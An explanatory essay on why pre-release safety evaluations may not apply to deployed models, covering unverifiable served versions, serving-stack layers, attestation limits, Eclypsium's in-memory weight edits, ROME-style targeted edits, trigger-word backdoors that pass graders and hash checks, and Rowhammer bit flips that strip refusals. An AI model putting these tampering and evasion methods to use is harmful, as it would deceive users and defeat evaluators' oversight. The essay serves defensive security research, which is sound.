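# AI safety evaluations and the integrity of the infrastructure beneath them

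## What a safety evaluation assumes about the machine running the model

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model does something harmful, such as explaining how to make a weapon or revealing a password it should protect. Most are behavioral, meaning that an evaluator sends the model chosen inputs and judges it by its outputs. AI companies run behavioral evaluations before they release a model and publish many of the results in a system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks.

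A language model's outputs depend on its weights, which are the numbers learned in training, and on the code that uses them. Running the model, called inference, takes expensive hardware, so many software developers send each request to the model provider's API (application programming interface), and a computer in a data center returns the answer. A safety test done before release applies to the people using the developer's product only if that computer runs the same weights and code that the evaluator tested.

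Take a developer who reads that a model went along with 0.1% of dangerous requests in testing, and who builds a chemistry tutor for schools on the model's API. The developer would like to conclude that the tutor will also go along with about 0.1% of such requests. Students may ask things that the evaluator never thought of, which is a familiar limit of testing. But suppose the test questions matched the students' questions perfectly. The conclusion would still need four premises:

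- The provider serves the same weights that the evaluator tested.
- The rest of the serving stack is the same. The serving stack is everything between the stored weights and the user's answer: hardware, firmware, operating system, drivers, inference software, system prompt and filters.
- Nobody has altered the runtime state, meaning the weights, prompts and settings as they stand in memory while the model is answering.
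- Whoever vouches for these things does so honestly.

Model developers acknowledge the general problem. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that controlling a deployed model requires trust that "our predeployment evaluations generalize". It describes a check on the model itself, which compares how often Beam remarks that it seems to be in a test during safety evaluations and in real traffic. This helps with a model that behaves better when it recognizes a test, but it would not reveal a change to the server.

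### Who can check the premises

A cryptographic hash is a good check on a model's weights. Anyone who has the file can compute this short string, which in practice changes if even one bit of the file does. A company that publishes its weights for download can also sign them digitally. NVIDIA signs models in its catalog so that customers can confirm who published a model and that nobody has altered it since. These checks cover weights in storage, and they require the file, so a developer who has only a model name to call through an API can't run them.

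*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines how reliably a model's name identifies the version being served. It scores nine companies that serve their own models through an API, using public documents and ordinary API access. Seven of the nine publish quantitative safety results. Only one, Anthropic, names a fixed, callable version of the model in its evaluation document, and even there some of the dangerous-capability scores are the highest across several internal versions. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request is the one in the safety document. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, for example, discusses "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main" but does not match them to the dated versions offered in the API. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months.

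*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes two reasons a provider might swap the weights. A smaller or more heavily compressed model costs less to run at busy times, and a variant without the safety training annoys fewer customers with refusals. These are motives, not recorded cases, but customers who suspect a swap may have trouble investigating it. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies either forbid benchmarking in their terms of service or restrict competitive use in language that could cover benchmarking.

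The same weights can also run in different systems. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two products share one underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, the model handled harmful requests better on the company's chat site, where a system prompt (standing instructions the operator places before the conversation) includes safety instructions, than on the API without a system prompt. The developer of the chemistry tutor uses the API. By contrast, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers agent tests run without the extra safeguards the company applies in production, so the served system may well do better than its score on those tests.

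Sometimes two models answer queries under one model's name. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic announced that an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer Fable 5's queries on some sensitive topics, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Outside testers then had to decide how to score those queries. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis included the older model's answers and got a blended score, while Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included those answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

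Anthropic disclosed that arrangement, but a developer has little chance of noticing an undisclosed one. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) show this with OpenAI's API in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*. The API could attach a code to each answer, the "system fingerprint", which OpenAI documents as identifying the configuration that served the request. Over two months in 2026, they sent the same prompt with the same settings to six model names and collected 69,600 of these codes. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, including dated versions that customers treat as fixed. OpenAI does not document exactly what the code reflects, so many of the changes may only indicate a different batch of hardware, with no effect on safety. But the code cannot be used to confirm that today's system is the same as last month's. Once a model is public, an outside auditor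 who tested it before release is in the same position as the developer.

Checking the runtime state requires privileged access, the power to read or change what other programs on a machine hold in memory or on disk. The machine's operator has this access, as does an intruder who has broken in deeply enough, but the company that trained the model may not. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) distinguishes the model owner, the user who supplies the data, and the service provider, often a cloud company, whose hardware runs the model. A model owner who rents servers can hash the weights before sending them and still not know what is in memory an hour later.

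The last assumption is honest reporting, and for an outsider all the others depend on it. The hosting company Replicate labels each deployment with a hash of its contents, which Abraham and Bucknall cite as proof that providers could tie a test to a fixed version if they chose. A hash is better than a name, but the customer still relies on Replicate to run the version whose hash it displays. Mike Bursell, who heads an industry group called the Confidential Computing Consortium, makes the general point in a talk, *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*: if I ask you to run my program in a protected environment because I don't trust you, your assurance that you have done so is no use to me.

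### The layers of the serving stack

Each layer of the serving stack supplies the layer above it with resources such as memory, files or processor time. Whoever controls a layer can therefore change what it supplies, and the software above usually has no second source to compare it with.

The application layer, at the top, consists of the developer's own product and the provider's prompts and filters. This software can rewrite a request before the model receives it and the answer afterward. It depends on the inference software to generate the answer.

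**Inference software** loads the weights, converts text into the units the model works with, wraps the conversation in a fixed template and runs the model. Someone who controls this software can load other weights or insert an instruction into the template, and the application will still receive an ordinary-looking reply. eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (August 2026) describes an attack at this level, in which researchers used a flaw in NVIDIA's NemoClaw software to reach Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine, and made a lasting change to a model's behavior. NVIDIA has fixed the flaw.

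**Container.** Operators usually package inference software in a container, a bundle that holds the program with its supporting files and limits what it can reach. Whoever builds or replaces the container decides which inference software runs. The limits restrict the program inside the container but not the operating system outside, which enforces them. Standard containers on a server share the operating system's core, called the kernel. For sensitive work, NVIDIA recommends running each group of containers in its own small virtual machine.

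**Operating system.** The kernel allocates memory to programs and carries out their reads and writes. An attacker who controls the kernel can change the weights while the inference software is using them, and can also show a security scanner the old values. Adding more protective software at this level does not fully solve the problem. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that one kernel module can switch off another.

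**Hypervisor.** The operating system often runs in a virtual machine. The hypervisor is the software that divides one physical server, the host, into several virtual machines and controls them. It assigns physical memory to each virtual machine, so it can read or change that memory without involving the operating system inside or leaving an entry in that system's logs.

**Firmware and management controller.** Firmware is software stored in the hardware's own chips. Some of it starts the hypervisor or operating system, and so could start an altered version instead. Some keeps running afterward. In *Open Source Firmware*, the engineer Jessie Frazelle describes a processor mode for handling hardware errors that is invisible to all the software above it, and calls it odd that the least visible code has the most privilege. Servers also carry a baseboard management controller, a small separate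 computer that lets administrators restart or repair the machine remotely. Eclypsium's *Securing Supply Chains for GenAI Models and Hardware* warns that a backdoor in this controller on NVIDIA's DGX servers could control all the software on the server, including models. Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks, but the warning follows from the controller's purpose.

**GPU.** The graphics processing unit does the arithmetic of inference and usually holds the weights in its own memory. If the weights change, every layer above passes on the altered result. The layers are not strictly stacked here, because the GPU takes its commands from a driver in the operating system. The host can therefore corrupt what the GPU holds, as well as receive corrupted results from it.

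Attacks at these depths are practical. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) presents a demonstration, made with NVIDIA, of a model altered through its infrastructure. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) reports the company's finding that the host machine is the easiest target. Eclypsium's *AI Infrastructure Assurance for Mission Critical Systems* (2026) also argues that a compromise of hardware or firmware makes the controls above it completely ineffective. That is somewhat too strong, because a filter on a separate, uncompromised server would still inspect the altered model's output. It would catch an obviously dangerous answer but probably miss a subtly wrong one. Safety training, however, exists only in the values of the weights, so it is lost when they change.

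### Integrity, confidentiality and evidence from hardware

The developer's inference from the 0.1% depends on integrity, which means that nobody has altered data or code without authority. Integrity is easily confused with confidentiality, which means that nobody can read data without authority. A thief who copies a model's weights breaches confidentiality and can run the copy without any filters. That is a serious harm, but the provider's customers still get the tested model. An intruder who changes openly published weights in a server's memory breaches integrity, even though the weights were never secret. Much of the relevant technology was developed around confidentiality, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic frame their whole design around keeping weights and user data secret.

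In a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware isolates part of a processor's work from the host's software and operators. Typically the chip encrypts the data in memory and decrypts it only inside the processor, so neither the operating system nor the hypervisor can read it or meaningfully change it. Confidential computing is the use of TEEs to protect data and code while they are in use.

Isolation alone would not show the developer what is running inside the TEE, so the hardware also takes a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the code and settings loaded there. A measurement identifies software but does not show whether it is safe, so a harmful program also has a valid measurement. It also covers only what its designers chose to include. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested this second limit in *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, using a simpler software version, a list of hashes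 for six components of a deployed system. They hid a malicious instruction in the conversation template, which was not on the list. Every hash matched, and the system gave harmful outputs on 86% of the requests that contained a trigger word.

Attestation is a signed statement from the hardware that reports a measurement (a hash) to a remote party, who can compare it with the expected value. On a GPU server, attestation has to cover the GPU as well as the main processor. The word has a looser meaning in AI governance. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* applies it to assurances that a signed hash does not provide, about a model's performance, fairness or robustness.

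Checking the signature depends on a root of trust, a component (usually a key fixed in a chip) that the rest of the verification assumes is trustworthy. Google's Titan chip plays this role. According to ACM Queue, Titan holds the server in reset, tests its own memory, verifies its own firmware, then verifies the firmware that will start the host, and only then lets the main processor run. An attacker who obtains the signing key can sign false measurements that a remote developer will accept. Attestation thus moves the developer's trust from the operator of the server to the maker of the chip. That is worthwhile for most threats, but there are many exceptions. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes malicious software supplied by the model provider, flaws in the inference code, side channels (leaks through things like timing) and physical attacks.

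### What a small altered share does to the violation rate

The premises matter in proportion to how often they fail and how badly. Let *v0* be the violation rate that the evaluator measured, *q* the share of requests served by an altered system, and *v1* the violation rate of that altered system. Then

deployed violation rate = (1 − *q*)·*v0* + *q*·*v1*

Suppose *v0* is 0.1%, *v1* is 60%, and 1% of requests reach the altered system. The overall violation rate is then 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 60%, or about 0.7%, which is seven times the tested rate. In a million dangerous requests, the developer would expect 1,000 violations but get nearly 7,000, of which 6,000 would come from the altered system. With the same *v0* and *v1*, sending about one request in 600 to the altered system is enough to make the overall rate twice the tested rate.

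The 1% and the 60% are both assumptions, but the 60% lies within a range that Su and colleagues observed. They added an instruction to the system prompt that took effect only when a trigger word appeared. On 58 requests with the trigger, three small open models gave harmful outputs 48%, 81% and 100% of the time. On the ordinary test tasks, without the trigger, the altered systems made the same decisions as the clean ones at least 96.6% of the time. Such an alteration has a low *v1* averaged over all traffic but a very high one for anyone who knows the trigger word.

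The share *q* is also an average. If a provider spreads everyone's requests evenly over a hundred servers and one of them is altered, *q* is 1% for every developer. If the chemistry tutor's requests all go to the altered server, its *q* is 100% and its violation rate is 60%, while other customers notice nothing.

A larger evaluation does not help with any of this. With a true rate of 0.1%, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.03 percentage points for 10,000 test items and about 0.003 for a million. The larger test measures *v0* more precisely, but every item still goes to the unaltered system before release, so the results would look the same whether *q* later turned out to be zero or 5%. The altered share in the example adds 0.6 percentage points, about nineteen times the standard error of the smaller test.

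Testing the live service is better, because some of the test items may reach the altered system. Whether that exposes it depends on the items. Su and colleagues prove a limit. Let ε be the average difference between the output distributions of the clean and the altered system on the evaluator's test inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. With *N* independently drawn items, no test of outputs can beat chance by more than *N*·ε. If ε is above zero, a number of items on the order of 1/ε² will tell the two systems apart. If ε is exactly zero, because the trigger never occurs in the test inputs, no number of items will. (Their experiment comes close to this case without quite establishing it, since matching decisions on a set of tasks is weaker evidence than matching output distributions.)

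A more capable grader did not help either. Across six kinds of tampering, simple scoring rules accepted 88.6% of the altered systems' outputs and GPT-5-nano, a commercial language model, accepted 94.1%, largely because those outputs answered the questions correctly. Comparing hashes flagged every change to a listed component without using any test items. It also flagged a harmless rewording of the system prompt, so someone still has to decide whether each mismatch matters.

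## Altering a running model in memory, as Eclypsium showed in 2026

Comparing hashes catches a change to a model's file, but not to the copy in memory that the model runs from when it answers questions. On October 29, 2026, the security firm Eclypsium published *Trusted AI Requires Trusted Infrastructure*, on research it did with NVIDIA. Its researchers changed a model's weights in the memory of a working server, which changed the model's answers. The company shared the work first with CNN, where Lyngaas (2026), in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, described the results as "faulty and dangerous answers".

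### What Eclypsium altered, and from where

In one example, the researchers altered the weights remotely, and the model then gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, the altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay home instead of seeking care at once. According to a Taiwanese news summary, *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), the attack takes less than a minute and users notice nothing. This is because an altered forecast still reads like an ordinary one, even if, to use invented figures, it gives 40% where the original model would have given 15%.

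Eclypsium also warns, in a passage Geller quotes, that a small change could bias a model that writes software toward "weakening certificate validation", the check that a program is connected to the intended server. The company describes this as a possibility and does not claim to have demonstrated it.

*AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish account of the CNN story, lists the conditions for the attack. The attacker must control either the server's baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer for remote administration, or its data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and operating system that takes over networking and encryption work from the main processor. Certain protective settings on the server must also be off. Access to the model through a chat window is not enough. Like other fast devices, a DPU can use direct memory access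 (DMA) to read and write the server's memory without going through the main processor. An attacker who controls the DPU can therefore change code and data in that memory without first breaking into the server's own operating system.

Other research suggests that attackers can gain this kind of control. In the conference talk *bootkit in front of a bootkit* (Lyakhov), an Eclypsium researcher showed how to bypass Secure Boot, the check that a machine starts only approved software, on NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU, and then attack the host's memory from there. NVIDIA's security team examined a BMC and found that it could write directly to the chip that stores the host's startup settings, which the team used to turn off Secure Boot on the host. That finding also weakens the condition about protective settings, because an attacker who controls the BMC may be able to turn some of them off. Such a change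 would usually take effect only after a restart, which an attentive operator might notice.

Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the subject. Its *AI Infrastructure* page advertises a platform that checks GPUs, servers and BMCs in AI data centers for tampering. Ten months before the demonstration, Eclypsium (2025) also announced that it had joined Inception, NVIDIA's program for startups, so NVIDIA's participation doesn't amount to an independent review. CNN asked two outside hardware security experts to look at the findings, and Kalaycı reports that both considered them credible. Their assessment is decent evidence that the attack works under the stated conditions, but much weaker evidence about how many production servers meet those conditions. Eclypsium has a reason to overestimate that number because it sells server audits.

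### Why a signed file does not settle the matter

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, maintains a scheme for signing models. The publisher computes a hash of each file that makes up the model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with a private key. Whoever downloads the model recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. The scheme detects damaged downloads, doctored copies on file-sharing sites and files swapped in the company's own storage.

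The server then copies the weights from the file into the GPU's memory and uses that copy to produce answers. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes Eclypsium's name for the problem, an "integrity gap" between the verified artifact and the state that produces the answers. The gap also covers system prompts and adapters (small sets of extra weights that specialize a model for a task), which sit in the same memory. Repeating the signature check an hour later would not reveal a change in memory, because the check would read the same untouched file and pass.

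In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026), two engineers at the security company Stealthium, reproduced this on a small scale. They served a small language model from a file on disk and asked it a question, then activated a malicious software library and asked the same question again. The library edited the weights in GPU memory as the model was preparing to answer. The second answer had a fundamentally different meaning from the first, although the file had not changed. Their model knew only a handful of questions and answers, so the test is weak evidence about large models. But it does show that a malicious package in the inference software can exploit the integrity gap without unusual hardware access.

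An operator could hash the weights again while they are in memory, but this is harder than hashing a file. Inference software often compresses the weights or divides them among several GPUs, so the contents of memory no longer match the file byte for byte, and the operator needs a second set of reference values. An attacker who needs less than a minute to alter the weights can also make a change and undo it between two hourly checks. An attacker who controls the host can show the checking program the old values.

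Stealthium, which sells monitoring software, traces each instruction sent to the GPU back to the code that issued it. In the company's own test, this tracing exposed the malicious library. A DPU with direct memory access can write to memory without issuing such an instruction.

Attestation, the signed hardware statement described earlier, also happens mostly at startup. NVIDIA calls the exchange "typically a one-time startup event". After that, the isolation of the trusted execution environment protects the weights, so attestation without strong isolation would leave the same gap as a signed file.

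### How an edit can change one answer and leave test scores alone

Eclypsium's examples are narrow, affecting a single forecast and a single piece of medical advice. Crude damage to the weights would make a model worse at everything, and people would notice. Research on model editing, which aims to correct outdated facts without retraining, explains how weights can be changed this precisely.

The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. It changes one matrix of weights in a middle layer of the model. When the model processes a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, that layer receives a list of numbers, *x*, that represents the subject. It multiplies *x* by the matrix *W*, and the result carries what the model has stored about the tower to the later layers. ROME replaces *W* with

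*W′* = *W* + *u*·*d*ᵀ

where *u* and *d* are also lists of numbers, or vectors. For any input *x*, the layer's output becomes

*W′x* = *Wx* + (*d*·*x*)·*u*

The vector *u* is the shift that turns the old fact into the new one, say from "in Paris" to "in Rome". The product *d*·*x* is a single number that determines how much of the shift each input receives. The editor chooses *d* so that this number is 1 for the Eiffel Tower and close to 0 for other subjects. The model then places the Eiffel Tower in Rome and leaves the Louvre in Paris.

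Long vectors make it easier to come close to 0 for nearly everything else. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, *x* has 16,384 entries. Two random vectors of that length typically overlap by about 1/√16,384, or 0.8%, so an unrelated subject would receive less than a hundredth of the shift. The vectors in a real model are not random, and those for related subjects overlap more, so ROME uses statistics about typical inputs to find the *d* that disturbs those inputs least.

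The matrix in GPT-J has about 67 million entries, roughly 1% of the model, and such an edit can alter nearly all of them. The edit is small in the sense that most entries change very little and 20,480 numbers (the entries of *u* and *d*) describe all the changes.

Meng and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 XL, an older open model, with thousands of false facts. After an edit, the model preferred the false fact to the true one in almost every case. The edits also had some effect on neighboring subjects, whose answers should have stayed the same. The share of correct preferences on those subjects fell from about 78% to about 75%.

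A general test has few questions about any one subject an attacker might edit. If 3 questions in 10,000 concern the edited subject and the edit flips all three answers, the score changes by 0.03 percentage points. In 2023 the company Mithril Security used ROME to make PoisonGPT, a version of GPT-J that named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. Its accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, was within 0.1 percentage points of the original's. ToxiGen has no questions about moon landings, and most of an evaluator's questions will be just as unrelated to whatever an attacker chooses to change.

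Microsoft researchers found another way to hide a change. TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* reports that in November 2026 they planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior activated by a trigger, by modifying a handful of dormant neurons. A neuron that stays inactive on ordinary inputs contributes nothing to the answers, so changing what it passes on has no effect until an unusual input activates it.

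It is less clear how well the ROME results carry over to Eclypsium's examples. ROME edits simple facts about a subject, whereas the chance of an invasion of Taiwan is a judgment that draws on many facts, and a change large enough to shift that judgment may disturb more of the model. An evaluator who suspected that topic could test it heavily and would probably find the difference, but the difficulty is guessing which topic to test. In the terms used earlier, ε is close to zero on a general test but not on a test about Taiwan.

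### NVIDIA's reply

An NVIDIA spokesperson reportedly said that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections effectively block these routes of attack. The obvious protection against a hostile DPU is the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), hardware that sits between devices and memory and checks each request against a table of the addresses the device may use. If the IOMMU is on and the table is set up properly, a compromised network card can reach the memory reserved for network traffic, but not the weights.

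The reply is correct, but someone has to turn the protection on. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, quotes an account of a different attack, which starts with bit flips on the GPU. According to that account, the IOMMU is off by default in the startup settings. Such protection is also not always enough, since another bit-flipping attack works even with a hardware safeguard switched on, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability*.

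The two companies disagree less than the headlines suggested. Eclypsium says its attack depends on how the protective settings are configured, and Kalaycı reports Eclypsium's view that security controls are only as good as their configuration and use. Eclypsium also maintains that the scenario isn't specific to NVIDIA's hardware. NVIDIA is describing a well-configured server, and Eclypsium a badly configured one. A developer who calls a model through an API can't tell which kind of server is running it, so knowing that strong protections exist is useful to the operator but does little to reassure the developer.

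NVIDIA also sells a stronger protection, confidential computing, which would help even if the operator is careless or dishonest, as long as the hardware isolation holds.

### Whether the attacker would bother with the weights

Altering a running model may be more complicated than an attacker needs. Someone who can write to a server's memory could instead change the model's answers before they are sent, load a different model or add a sentence to the system prompt, none of which requires knowing where the model stores a belief. But the options differ in what evidence they leave and how long they last.

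| Change | What a defender could notice | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting answers on their way out | Foreign code that has to stay on the server and handle every answer | As long as that code keeps running |
| Swapping the whole model | A large load into memory, and different answers on every topic | Until the next reload, or longer if the attacker also replaces the file, which a hash check would catch |
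| Adding to the system prompt | Extra text, which may show up in logs and which the model may repeat to a user | Until the software builds the prompt afresh |
| Editing weights in memory | Different answers on the chosen topic, with no changed file and no code that has to stay | Until the server reloads the weights |

These entries come from reasoning about how the parts work, not from measured detection rates, and a skilled attacker could make some of them less clear-cut. They still suggest that the objection is right for some purposes. An attacker who wants to deceive one person once, or target only one customer's account, would do better to rewrite the answers, because an edit to the weights affects everyone whose requests reach that server. Adding a line to the system prompt is probably easiest. Su and colleagues got harmful outputs from small models this way in the experiments described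 in the previous section.

Rewriting a model's answers becomes harder as the conversation goes on. A chat model receives the earlier messages along with each new one, and it may contradict a forged answer that it would not have given. If the patient with chest pain asks "Are you sure?", the unaltered model may well say to call an ambulance. The attacker's code then has to catch that reply too and write a convincing substitute within seconds. The attacker has even more to keep consistent when an AI agent works through dozens of steps, each built on the last. If the attacker alters the weights instead, the follow-up answers come from the same altered model and are more likely to agree with the first. They may still disagree, because an edit aimed at one phrasing of a question can miss another.

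So the weights are a sensible target for an attacker who wants a lasting bias on one topic without keeping software running on the server. Governments are the most likely attackers of this kind, and 何 reports Eclypsium's warning that states including China, Russia and the United States could use such methods against chosen users. The choice among the four matters less to the developer of the chemistry tutor than to the attacker, because in each case students would be using a system that the evaluator never tested.

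An edit made only in memory disappears when the machine restarts, whereas replaced files and added software can stay on the disk for an investigator to find. An operator who reboots a suspect server therefore gets the tested model back but loses the altered weights, which may have been the best evidence of what happened.

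## Flipping single bits in memory to change a model

Eclypsium's researchers needed control of a privileged component to write to a server's memory. Rowhammer requires much less access. An attacker runs an ordinary program that repeatedly reads its own data, and this flips bits in nearby data that the program has no permission to access.

Some researchers study how a few flipped bits would affect an AI model, usually by changing a copy of its weights in software. Others study whether an attacker can actually flip bits in a GPU's memory.

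### How Rowhammer works

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. To read anything in a row, the chip activates the whole row, which drains some charge from the rows beside it. Charge also leaks on its own, so the chip refreshes each row every few tens of milliseconds. If a program activates one row often enough between two refreshes, a weak cell nearby can lose so much charge that the chip misreads it, and the refresh then writes the wrong value back.

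Researchers demonstrated this systematically on ordinary computer memory in 2014. Newer chips have smaller cells and are generally easier to disturb. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites a drop in the number of activations needed to flip a bit, from 139,000 in DDR3 chips to about 10,000 in the next generation, DDR4. Memory makers responded with a defense that looks for heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbors early, but it can track only a limited number of rows, and attackers have repeatedly found ways around it.

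The attacker can flip only some bits, because each chip has its own weak cells in fixed places and a given cell typically flips in only one direction.

### Why one bit can change a weight so much

Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, with one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. Its value is normally

value = (−1)^*s* × 2^(*E* − 15) × (1 + *m*/1024)

where *s* is the sign bit, *E* is the number in the exponent bits and *m* is the number in the fraction bits. For a weight of 0.5, *E* is 14 and *m* is 0. The top exponent bit is worth 16, so flipping it from 0 to 1 raises *E* to 30, and the weight becomes 2^15, or 32,768. One flip has made it 65,536 times larger. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, use this example and compare it with a flip in the last fraction bit, which changes 0.5 to about 0.5005.

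Every weight between −2 and 2 has a 0 in the top exponent bit, and nearly all of a model's weights are in that range, so almost any of them could grow this way. The model multiplies each weight by an input and adds up the products, so one product that is 65,536 times too large can outweigh all the others. In bfloat16, another common 16-bit format with a longer exponent, the same flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38.

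### What a few flips do to a model

Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *PrisonBreak*, found that 5 to 25 flips are enough to remove most of a model's refusals. They tested ten open models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights, on 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts. An automated classifier judged that the models gave harmful answers to an average of 9% of the requests before the flips and 90% afterward, when individual models ranged from 80% to 98%. Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks fell by only 2.3 percentage points, from an average of about 62%. The researchers made these flips in software and assumed that an attacker could change any bit.

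Keeping the loss of accuracy small took some effort. An older bit-flip attack, adapted to the same task, lowered accuracy by more than 15 points, and some models answered harmful requests by repeating the word "sure". For comparison, a known editing method that removes refusals by changing billions of weights got harmful answers to 80% of the requests.

The developer of the chemistry tutor would probably not notice a two-point drop in accuracy. But an evaluator who sent ten of the HarmBench requests to the altered model would likely get about nine harmful answers instead of one. Removing all refusals is therefore much easier to detect than changing the answer to one question about Taiwan, as long as somebody tests the live service and reaches the altered server.

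Inspecting the model's internals might not reveal the change. In one of the ten models, the internal signal that normally accompanies a refusal was almost as strong after the flips as before, although the model now complied. A monitor that checked for the loss of this signal could therefore miss the flips.

The attacker needs a copy of the model's weights, or those of a closely related model, to find the right bits. The search took about nine days on one GPU for a model with 7 billion weights. When Coalson and colleagues found bit flips using an early version of a model and applied them to the finished version, the finished version gave harmful answers 70% of the time. The rate was as low as 16% between less closely related models. A company that fine-tunes an open model and keeps the result secret is therefore only partly protected.

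The *PrisonBreak* models used 16-bit weights, but many operators compress weights to 8 or 4 bits to save memory. *On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks* (Zahran, Tahmasivand and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 150 simulated bit flips on three open models (Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-4-mini) in four weight formats. Before any flips, the models gave harmful answers to 4% to 18% of the HarmBench requests. The ranges below cover the three models.

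| Format of the weights | Harmful answers after 25 flips | Harmful answers after 150 flips |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit floating point | 79–92% | 85–93% |
| 8-bit floating point | 3–17% | 1–67% |
| 8-bit integer | 26–52% | 74–86% |
| 4-bit integer | 42–84% | 81–85% |

The compressed formats scale each group of weights to fill the available range, so a flip can't make a weight much larger than the largest one already in its group. This limit can't fully explain why the 8-bit formats resist flips, because 4-bit integers have the same limit and two of the three models in that format were almost as vulnerable as with 16-bit weights.

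Zahran and colleagues did not report ordinary benchmark scores, so they have not ruled out that 150 flips badly damaged some of the models. Their measurements of harmfulness are also unreliable in places. For the 8-bit floating-point version of Llama-3-8B, one automated judge labeled 60% of the answers harmful before any flips, while two others labeled 3% to 4% harmful.

Compressing a model after the attack gave less protection. When the researchers altered two 16-bit models and then converted them to either 8-bit format, the rate of harmful answers stayed within 3 points of its previous level. Conversion to 4-bit integers lowered the rate by 24 points in one model and 45 in the other.

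A single bit flip can destroy a model's abilities. Guo and colleagues simulated this on seven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with up to 14 billion weights. With bfloat16 weights, one flip reduced accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to zero in models that had scored between 53% and 77%. Guessing would give 25%, so the models had evidently stopped producing usable answers. The researchers picked flips that kept the changed weight within the normal range for its layer, so a check for oversized weights would have missed them. In the largest model, they found 40 bits, any one of which could do this. That model has well over 200 billion bits, so a random flip is very unlikely to hit one of the 40.

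Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, report that single flips can also cause harmful output. They worked with Qwen and DeepSeek models in a file format popular for running models on one's own machine. The flips they selected to cause harmful output got past the models' safety training in 91% of samples, but also cut average accuracy to about 5%, compared with 57% after random flips. An attacker would have trouble keeping such an inaccurate model in service unnoticed. The researchers also report making a real flip in as little as 31.7 seconds, with a program running on the victim's own machine.

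An attacker can also flip bits to make a model produce particular outputs. Coalson and colleagues describe earlier work in which Cai and colleagues corrupted a translation model so that it produced text the attacker chose.

### Whether an attacker can flip bits on a GPU

Until 2025, Rowhammer research concentrated on the memory used by CPUs. GPU memory takes longer to answer each request and refreshes more often, so an attacker has less time to disturb a row. NVIDIA also doesn't publish how its GPUs arrange data in memory. GPUHammer overcame these obstacles on the RTX A6000, a workstation card that some cloud companies also rent out. Its memory is GDDR6, a type common in graphics cards. After about 30 hours on each of four memory banks (sections of a memory chip), GPUHammer found eight bit flips in total.

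The attackers used some of these flips against five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. When a flip hit the top exponent bit of a weight, the best classifier's accuracy fell from 80% to less than 0.1%, no better than guessing among the test's 1,000 categories. Flips in the fraction bits changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The attackers moved the model around in memory at random rather than choosing which weight to hit, and one of the damaging flips took about eight attempts.

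In 2026 three teams found a more powerful use for bit flips, in attacks named GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge (The Hacker News, 2026). A GPU keeps page tables, which translate the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory and so determine what memory each program can reach. A flip in the right entry can give an attacker's program access to the page table itself, which the program can then rewrite to reach all of the GPU's memory.

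*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used this access on an A6000 to copy a language model's weights and steal cryptographic keys. It also changed one instruction in a standard NVIDIA math library while the library was in GPU memory, which cut the accuracy of models that used the library from as much as 80% to zero. The weights were unchanged, so an operator who repeatedly hashed them in memory would have found nothing wrong.

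GPUBreach also gained root access (full administrative control) on the host, even with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU restricts which memory devices can access, but it has to let the GPU write to some of the GPU driver's buffers. The researchers corrupted data in those buffers, and because the driver relied on that data, they could take over the operating system. GDDRHammer and GeForge also reached the host's memory, but only with the IOMMU off.

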